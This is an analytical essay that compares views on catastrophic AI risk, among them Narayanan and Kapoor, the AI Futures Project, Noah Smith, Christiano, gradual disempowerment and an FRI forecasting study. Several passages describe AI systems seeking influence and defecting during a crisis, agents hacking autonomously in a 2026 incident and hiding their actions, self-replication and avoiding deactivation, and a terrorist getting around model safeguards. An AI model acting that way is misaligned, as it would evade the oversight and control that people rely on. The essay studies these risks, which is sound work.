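The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. In September 2026 he turned down a public debate with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who also worked on *AI 2027*, and sent him an open letter instead. In the part Alexander quotes, Pinker describes an intelligent system as "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others", and adds that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

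Alexander replies that OpenAI's GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than its GPT-3, and that his argument requires nothing more. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI benchmark scores. Models that are better at translation, for example, also tend to be better at writing sonnets and at forecasting. Even if a model's abilities are uneven, the weakest will eventually exceed ours if they all keep improving. Alexander and the AI Futures Project cite a spoof paper which "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human, because size, like intelligence, has several dimensions. A cruise ship is certainly bigger than a person, even if it is unclear whether a long, thin snake is.

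He also reminds Pinker that Pinker has doubted since 2019 that language models would get much better, and that they kept improving. That record is a good reason not to expect progress to stop just above today's models. It is a weaker reply to Pinker's point about experiments, because a drug trial takes months however clever its designer is, although a cleverer designer might need fewer trials.

According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese news report on his letter, Pinker also thinks scenarios like the "paperclip maximiser", in which an AI sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such a desire. Pinker's other objection is that the scenario assumes an AI with one goal and nothing to restrain it. This is harder to answer, and it resembles Thorstad's criticism of instrumental convergence.

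According to the same report, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 20%, and wants an international agreement to slow AI development.

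### Accidents, arms races and misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor would make developers and users responsible for accidents. They expect market forces to prevent many accidents, since unreliable AI is bad for business, and they want regulation where market forces fall short. They don't want a person to approve everything an AI does, because the person would soon approve things without thinking, or the company would lose to a less careful rival. They prefer existing engineering methods such as monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and the "least privilege" rule, which gives a program access only to what its task requires.

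Competition could push companies to neglect such precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers did the same until regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety. They think caution has already helped companies succeed in self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

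"AI as Normal Technology" leaves military AI out of its analysis, but the AI Futures Project thinks no account of arms races can do that. America's most advanced AI comes from companies like OpenAI and Google, so a government afraid of falling behind China might be unwilling to restrain them. The paper's historical examples are little help here, because no regulator can impose the same rules on the United States and China as a national regulator could on every steamboat company.

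Narayanan and Kapoor say that building an AI model nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer that can't be used for bad things. They give the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model that refused to help write emails would be useless to honest people, so the better defences are spam filters, safer browsers and staff training. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can still deter casual offenders.

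The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls could work while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail against a hostile superintelligence. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Israel's spy agency Mossad and everyone else. A good password stops only the second group. Organisations that expect a spy agency to target them also have to worry about their own staff's loyalty, and alignment addresses the same worry about AI. The two groups therefore disagree about control mainly because they disagree about how powerful AI will become.

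### Whether misalignment is a "speculative" risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. They mean that the true risk might be zero, and that researchers could find out whether it is. In early 2025, for instance, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The uncertainty came from limited measurements, and more measurements removed it. The risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

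They also doubt that anyone would put an AI in charge of something important if it took instructions too literally. The AI would first have to do well at less important jobs, where such a fault would show up.

The AI Futures Project, which quotes these passages, thinks the distinction fails. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus disagree widely about nuclear war before 2050, with a quarter below 16% and a quarter above 40%. Facts that nobody has yet established could settle either question, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI will behave like an agent. The group adds that in early March 2020 some people similarly dismissed the new coronavirus because a global pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. As an example of a company skipping the earlier tests, it cites an untested 2025 update that led Grok, the chatbot built into X, to call itself "MechaHitler".

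What governments should do in the meantime matters more than the dispute over the word "speculative." Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously several risks that are hard to estimate, including inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust. They object to justifying drastic measures with numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, because they think those estimates have no sound basis.

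### Why they prefer resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend *resilience*, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand unexpected events. The main alternative is *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep dangerous AI in as few hands as possible. They compare it with the control of nuclear weapons, which has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though inspectors could concentrate on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because its basic techniques are well known and other countries can match the leading systems within months.

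Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some restrictions. They think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they describe controls on chip exports as modest. They want stronger justification for measures that act on harms nobody has demonstrated, restrict people who aren't responsible for those harms, or bypass ordinary lawmaking.

They also see a dilemma in whether to limit who may build advanced AI. Limits might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, they would concentrate the market in a few companies. Encouraging open AI, which anyone can download and modify, would reduce that concentration but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. The AI Futures Project says that few if any safety groups want to ban open AI while leaving the big companies unrestricted. Its members expect those companies to reach dangerous capabilities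 first, and think that limits on them would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. They also doubt that more defensive AI would help if the defenders' systems were misaligned too, as in their scenario, where American and Chinese AIs built to oppose each other make a deal.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, sees concentrated control as the bigger danger. In October 2023 he wrote on X that if warnings about AI led governments to ban open research, a few companies would control the technology, and that this would be the real catastrophe. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) similarly argues that wide access lets defenders secure their own systems, and that AIs from different developers could check one another. Naam would reconsider if he believed that a single model could by itself pose "a material extinction risk",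 so his preference for open AI depends partly on his view of the risk of AI takeover.

### What changed in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was a difficult case for a theory that predicts companies will control their systems. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit three mistakes in their original essay. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test a model, and they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities would be, and so how quickly it could improve at hacking.

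The first admission affects the core of their argument. Slow diffusion gives society time to adapt to products as they spread, but it does not protect against a system that causes damage before its developer releases it. The AI Futures Project had already said that AI companies were the adopters that mattered most.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support much of their view. They say that known control methods would have prevented the attack and that OpenAI hadn't used them. They expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment, but add that control isn't solved and will need investment as agents improve. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how the companies are run.

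They also claim that the agents' behaviour supports their "continuity hypothesis", because it became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. This is encouraging, but we would expect the incidents we hear about to involve the agents that are worst at hiding. An early warning also doesn't mean that companies will respond to it.

In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, another essay from that autumn, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor concede more to the safety movement. They argue that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, but they agree with the movement that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated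 that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, but governments still didn't prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider cybersecurity even worse, because the field does not routinely study catastrophic risks. Before AI was a factor, Narayanan was teaching students that a chain of failures could take down most of the internet for a long time. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the whole internet, Narayanan and Kapoor called his wording somewhat hyperbolic but said the claim deserved study. They fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from such dangers. Coxon's resignation got far more coverage than the hacking that came before it.

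These concessions bring Narayanan and Kapoor's view closer to that of people who fear superintelligence. An ordinary hazard can kill tens of millions of people or cripple the systems a modern society depends on. But unlike those who fear superintelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor think people would remain able to respond.

### What the two camps agree on

The AI Futures Project described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". Both sides want transparency from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, reports of dangerous incidents and cooperation between countries.

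In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks before long, though it might still fail at everyday tasks. They also agreed that alignment remained unsolved, and that governments should watch for any company secretly using AI to rapidly improve its own systems.

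The economy in 2026 has so far looked normal. Kapoor and Narayanan report that in the spring the journalist Derek Thompson found average American growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. The two camps had jointly predicted this for the period before strong AGI, so it doesn't favor either one. The summer's attacks support the statement that alignment is unsolved, but the camps disagree about whether better control could make up for that.

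Nothing in 2026 has settled whether strong AGI is close. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) caution that OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 is not a reason to adopt their view, since their thesis never depended on AI methods improving slowly. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute it. The AI Futures Project puts the start of runaway self-improvement between about 2027 and 2035, so its forecast could fail within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for the end of the "normal" period, and the AI Futures Project complains that it couldn't get them to commit to one.

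## The view that the worst dangers come from people and institutions using AI

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to escape human control. Other writers think AI could cause a catastrophe just as large without any system seizing power. One route is misuse, in which an obedient AI supplies the skills needed by someone who wants to cause mass death. The other is a slower process in which people hand one job after another to AI until they have no real influence over their economy, government or culture.

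### Why Noah Smith became more worried

The economist Noah Smith, author of the newsletter Noahpinion, became much more worried about AI in early 2026 without becoming more worried about superintelligence. In December 2025 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 0.1%. A couple of months later he put the chance that it would cause either extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10%, in an interview with Liron Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* (P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster.) Smith said his earlier figure for collapse might have been 1%, so the comparable increase was about tenfold.

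He still thinks a superintelligence would have little reason to kill people. He worries about the period before one exists, because he expects AI to become extremely capable and able to act by itself before it has stable goals of its own. He compares such a system to a genie that grants wishes, and told Shapira that "a genie is more dangerous than a god".

In 2023, Smith argued that language models could only talk, so they could destroy humanity only by persuading people to do it or teaching them how. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he now thinks he overlooked that computer code is a language too. A model that can write and run programs by itself can affect anything that depends on software.

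Smith thinks an AI would need to control mines, chip factories and robot production to replace humanity, and that robotics is too rudimentary for that to happen soon. Starvation could come faster, because nearly all farm machinery in rich countries depends on software. If AI wrote that software and it stopped working, too few human programmers might be left to repair it. Smith cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which developers who learned a new tool with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz about it than those who coded by hand. But no company has a monopoly on AI, so he expects people could use one company's system to repair what another's had broken.

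Competition between AI companies gives much less protection against Smith's greatest fear, bioterrorism, because an attacker needs only one model with weak safeguards. He imagines that once virology laboratories are largely automated, a terrorist could get around a model's safeguards, have it design viruses far deadlier than the one that causes COVID-19, and use it to break into laboratories that can make them. Smith isn't a biologist and says he doesn't know whether this is possible. He takes it seriously partly because he doubts that every laboratory in the world would keep people involved when full automation would be more productive.

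His reasons are more useful than his number. Several AI models first gave him an estimate of 1.5%, and he pressed them with further considerations until they reached 10%. He also looked at a 2023 study in which forecasters' answers clustered near zero and near 10%, and decided that people should act as if the second group was right. That argument supports caution, but it doesn't show that 10% is the more accurate figure.

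Smith also thinks it is much easier to destroy civilisation than to wipe out humanity. An engineered plague might therefore kill as many people as a hostile superintelligence would in its first attack, but only the superintelligence could then hunt down the survivors.

### How much AI helped beginners in a laboratory

An attacker working in an ordinary laboratory needs practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI can supply it. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production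 of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

The AI group did no better on the main measure, which was completing the three central tasks. Four of its 77 members completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

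So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and superforecasters had also overestimated the beginners, predicting 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chance of success.

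The participants could use OpenAI's o3, the model that had outperformed most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Evidently, beginners need more than good answers to an expert's questions. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong answers, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

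Trained people might get more out of the same models because they can recognise bad suggestions and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues cite other studies in which AI helped qualified researchers work faster, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. By October 2026, even the newest model in the trial was more than a year old. But the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and the models ran without their developers' safety filters.

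The trial is only indirect evidence about Smith's scenario, because Hong and colleagues tested whether AI could make up for people's lack of laboratory skill, while Smith imagines laboratories that no longer need manual work. His fear therefore depends more on how far laboratories automate and how well they protect their computers than on how quickly a beginner can learn.

People could also misuse AI to gain power. One reader of *Updated thoughts on AI risk* commented that once AI ran armies and much of the economy, even a perfectly obedient system would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. The head of an AI company, for example, might use it to set up a lasting dictatorship. Catastrophe could also come more slowly, without a dictator. Another reader feared that machines able to do all human work would turn ordinary people from a source of profit into a cost.

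### When AI pursues what people can measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) offers an alternative to the picture of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. The first half describes a slow failure that begins because some goals are easier to measure than others. For example, a campaign can learn how to get Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but trial and error is much less help in finding out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants.

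Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects measurable goals to crowd out the ones people care about. A police force might use AI to reduce the number of complaints. It could do this at first by preventing crime, but eventually by hiding failures and pressuring people not to complain. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their AI advisers manipulated them into thinking they were influencing the world.

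For a while, people would fix such problems by choosing better measures. As the system became more complicated, they would need AI to find the fixes, and they would have to judge that AI by something measurable too. Most people would meanwhile be getting richer, so people might never all agree that something had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

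Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why people would eventually be unable to reverse these changes. He imagined them delegating their work to AI equivalent to 100 billion employees. They would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop them if they tried to reverse course.

This makes the slow failure harder to distinguish from a takeover. A commenter on Christiano's *What failure looks like* complained that it led readers to think there would be no robot armies. The commenter argued that if AI ran the armed forces, people who finally tried to regain control would be met with military force they couldn't overcome. The second half of the essay is closer still to a takeover. In the first half, people could lose control even if no AI sought power, but the second describes AI systems that seek influence, behave well while that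 serves them, and stop cooperating during a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack.

### Collapse after many smaller failures

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive risk is a single abrupt event, such as the escape of a misaligned superintelligence, that destroys humanity or its prospects. An accumulative risk builds through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

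Her example is set in 2040. Disinformation has destroyed public trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers use networks of household devices to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. Riots break out, and order is harder to restore because people no longer believe official information. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

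Most of these problems are ordinary hazards, and Narayanan and Kapoor already want governments to prepare for some of them. Kasirzadeh thinks they could become an existential danger by making one another worse. She therefore rejects the usual separation between researchers who study the social harms of AI and those who study extinction. She thinks governments need both central oversight of the most advanced systems and separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find.

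One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That is good evidence that a collapse could spread around the world, but not that it would be permanent. She doesn't explain what would prevent the survivors from rebuilding, even over centuries, so her scenario is a stronger argument for a global catastrophe than for an existential one. She also doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, so it is hard to tell whether society is approaching one.

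### How institutions might stop needing people

People could also lose their influence during an economic boom. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions have always needed human work and thought to function. As a result, nobody has seen how they would behave without that input.

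In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others to people, but AI might eventually do almost any cognitive task better than a person. Wages would then lose their importance, and so would most people's preferences about what the economy produces.

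Each step towards this could make sense to the person taking it. A company that requires human approval for every investment will be slower than a competitor that lets AI decide. Minimum wage laws, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human workers, but few such rules apply to AI. Students have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon acquire. If fewer of them learn it, employers have even more reason to use AI.

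Governments, too, depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out orders. This gives people some power even under a dictatorship. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that used AI for these jobs would need less cooperation from its citizens, but a country that refused to use it might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. This danger isn't inevitable, since Norway has a lot of oil money and remains a democracy, though it already was one when it found the oil.

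So far, an ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it would also lose the people who spread it. AI could remove this limit on harmful ideas by creating and spreading ideas itself. Each person's choice to rely on AI may still be reasonable, since an AI companion can offer a lonely person more patience than anyone they know. Kulveit and colleagues give the mostly harmless early example of "Sydney", an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and those posts became part of the training data for later models. With a few lines of prompting, even another company's model would behave similarly.

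Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In "relative disempowerment", people remain comfortable, perhaps living on payments from the state, but have less and less say in what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can pay more for land and energy. Extinction might follow. Much as in the story of the superintelligence that calculates pi, people would die because something else had a use for their resources, but they would lose those resources through a long series of ordinary transactions.

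Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, society as a whole could still move further from what people want. An honest AI adviser might warn a company director about this problem, but her company would still have to compete with others that ignored it.

People disagree about how bad the milder outcome would be. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, thinks humanity's destiny is already mostly outside its control. But he has always expected something to supersede humanity, and his optimistic version of that future resembles Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs run civilisation and look after the people in it. Kulveit and colleagues think losing the ability to direct the economy would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell.

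### Would people notice and correct course?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may be unable to stop this even if they see it happening, because the same pressures would weaken every institution they might use to protect themselves. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy things, but they would depend on the state instead of funding it, and the state would have less reason to listen to them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on influencing politicians and the public, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, which offers some hope.

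People might also lose the ability to object. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that every decision that bypasses people weakens the institutions where they exercise judgement. Eventually they would lack the expertise and standing to challenge an AI's decisions, though they could still vote. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that humanity has no central authority or agreed goals, and has survived partly because its many separate parts don't all fail in the same way. If they all relied on a few similar AI models, that protection would weaken.

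These replies explain how people could fail to correct course, but they don't show that failure is likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment takes more than dependence on AI, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh assumes uninterrupted AI progress, as do Kulveit and colleagues. A long pause would give people time to rebuild skills and change laws.

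The argument about institutions also depends on AI eventually replacing people in nearly every role. Workers, taxpayers and soldiers would keep much of their bargaining power if many jobs still needed humans. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to track the change, such as measuring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

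### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

In August 2020, before most of these works appeared, researchers in AI safety and governance already disagreed about which route was most likely. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent questions to 135 of them and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of each of these explanations:

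- *Superintelligence*: a single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- *Influence-seeking*: many AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically, as in the second half of Christiano's essay.
- *Easily measured goals*: people lose influence for good because AI pursues the wrong measures, as in the first half.
- *War*: people fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without developments in AI.
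- *Misuse*: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.
- *Other*: anything else.

The median estimates for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had the highest median, at 20%. (Medians of separate questions need not add up to 100%.) Respondents disagreed widely despite the similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, but 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

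The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the first three scenarios, which all involve misaligned AI. 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since they began working in the field. Carlier and colleagues suggest that some of them may have come to expect another disaster to happen first.

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a commentary on the results, described it as surprising that war and misuse hadn't scored higher, because people could do terrible things with AI before anyone built a superintelligence. It also reported that people working in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse than technical researchers did.

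The estimates for each scenario show how these researchers divided the risk, so someone who considered an AI catastrophe very unlikely could still have given misuse a large share. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, their median estimate of the overall chance of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, but individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The survey's wording was unclear about whether to count a disaster that better AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war in a world that never developed AGI. The respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so their estimates can't reflect the coding agents that changed Smith's mind.

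## What concerned and sceptical forecasters found they disagree about

The 2020 survey recorded how researchers divided up the risk, but not why one put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 100%. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, paid 22 people whose views were similarly far apart to find out why they disagreed. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's position fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues released the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

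### Who took part

The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in a tournament that FRI ran in 2022. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected them to put the chance above 10%. FRI began choosing them from names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because FRI chose people whose views it expected to differ widely, the study can help explain such disagreements but can't show how common they are.

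The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31, partly because the sceptics had extra reading and three question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. Participants also argued on an online forum.

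The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one, since it excludes an AI takeover that leaves a large and prosperous population alive.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
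|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even after two months, the most worried sceptic's forecast was lower than that of the least worried concerned participant. Forecasts moved only slightly, and much of that movement had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to a takeover that people survive, which doesn't necessarily mean they thought AI was less dangerous.

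The two groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive. FRI also asked them how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, which is closer but still very far apart.

### How to score a crux

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned 37 into precise questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. They estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and then made a conditional forecast of existential catastrophe if it was. Their forecast for a "no" follows by arithmetic, because the two conditional forecasts have to average out to the person's overall forecast. If U stands for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, then

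P(U | no) = [P(U) − P(yes) × P(U | yes)] / P(no)

One of the questions concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. These are the answers of a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom the study calls Blake and Yael:

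| | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe: current forecast | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A crux gets two scores. Its *value of information* is how far one person expects the answer to move them:

VOI = P(yes) × D(P(U | yes), P(U)) + P(no) × D(P(U | no), P(U))

where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). D is the average improvement in a forecaster's score from using probability *a* instead of *b*, if *a* is right and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

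For Yael, the value is about 0.003. That means little by itself, so the study compares it with the value of learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which is the most anyone could learn. The METR question would give Yael 1.35% of that value and, by the same formula, Blake only about 0.01%.

The other score, the *value of discrimination*, is how far a crux would be expected to narrow the gap between two people. Blake and Yael are now 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would put them 30.3 points apart, and a no 19.2. They also disagree about how likely a yes is, so the study combines their estimates into one of about 22%. Weighted by that figure, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, or one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%. (Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the gap in points, which gives a slightly larger reduction of 1.2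 points.)

Blake and Yael would disagree more if METR found these abilities. But both think METR probably won't find them, which would somewhat reassure Yael, so they expect their views to converge.

### The best cruxes and how little they settle

The METR question was the study's strongest crux for bringing people's views together. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both its ten-minute and hour-long versions. Another fairly good crux was whether the computing power needed for the best results in some major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month, which both groups would take as a sign that AI was improving itself.

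The questions that mattered most to one group mostly didn't matter to the other. Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. For sceptics, the best question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't move. On average, though, the answer to this question would be expected to widen the gap between the median pair by about 10%, because the researchers probably won't change their minds, and the concerned participant would then become a little more worried.

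A theoretical solution to alignment that most experts accepted would lower the median concerned participant's forecast to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Demonstrations mattered more to sceptics, such as an AI found to have influenced an election on its own initiative. They thought this very unlikely, but it would raise their median forecast about tenfold, to 1%.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in either group wouldn't change their forecast at all if the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required testing of AI systems before deployment. Much faster growth mattered more. The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 43%, while the sceptics' was 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely,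 eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as evidence that people could control very powerful AI, and others as evidence that such AI existed.

There is also a logical limit on how far any crux could have moved the sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a better than 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because their possible future forecasts have to average out to their present one. During the project, one sceptic thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and realised that it might therefore already be too low. They raised it tenfold, to one in ten million.

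The scores are shaky. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their 22 participants to see how the rankings might differ with other people, only a few questions reliably stayed near the top. People's answers also changed when they had more time. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that these would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%, but after an hour the median was 17%, below their starting forecast. Answers in the hour-long version ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants presumably thought that such disasters would frighten governments into acting.

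Concerned participants didn't expect new AI policies to change their forecasts much, but several lowered their forecasts during the project because of political attention to AI. People may not be good at predicting what will change their minds.

### What has happened since

Most of the questions remain open until 2030, but the 2026 attack on Hugging Face may have come close to answering one of the sceptics' more informative ones. That question is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy one of its own systems, costing at least $10 million, after the system displays "power-seeking behavior". Autonomous hacking counts as such behaviour, but for the answer to be yes, OpenAI must also have tried to disable the system itself, not just stopped the test.

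In 2023 the median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%, so a yes would be some evidence for the concerned group's short-range judgement. It would do little to resolve the larger dispute, because the sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe would rise to 0.2% and the concerned group's to 30%, leaving them further apart in percentage points than before.

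The two groups might not agree on what the attack showed. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people who already expect dangerous AI will picture an alarming event when they read a question like this, while sceptics will picture one that only technically qualifies. Kapoor and Narayanan, for instance, saw the attack as a failure to use known safeguards, but someone more worried could see it as an early sign of systems that ignore the limits people set for them.

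The attack doesn't settle the METR question, which requires evidence of all three abilities. Two concerned participants thought avoiding deactivation would be by far the hardest, because a system running on rented computers leaves records that people can use to trace its copies.

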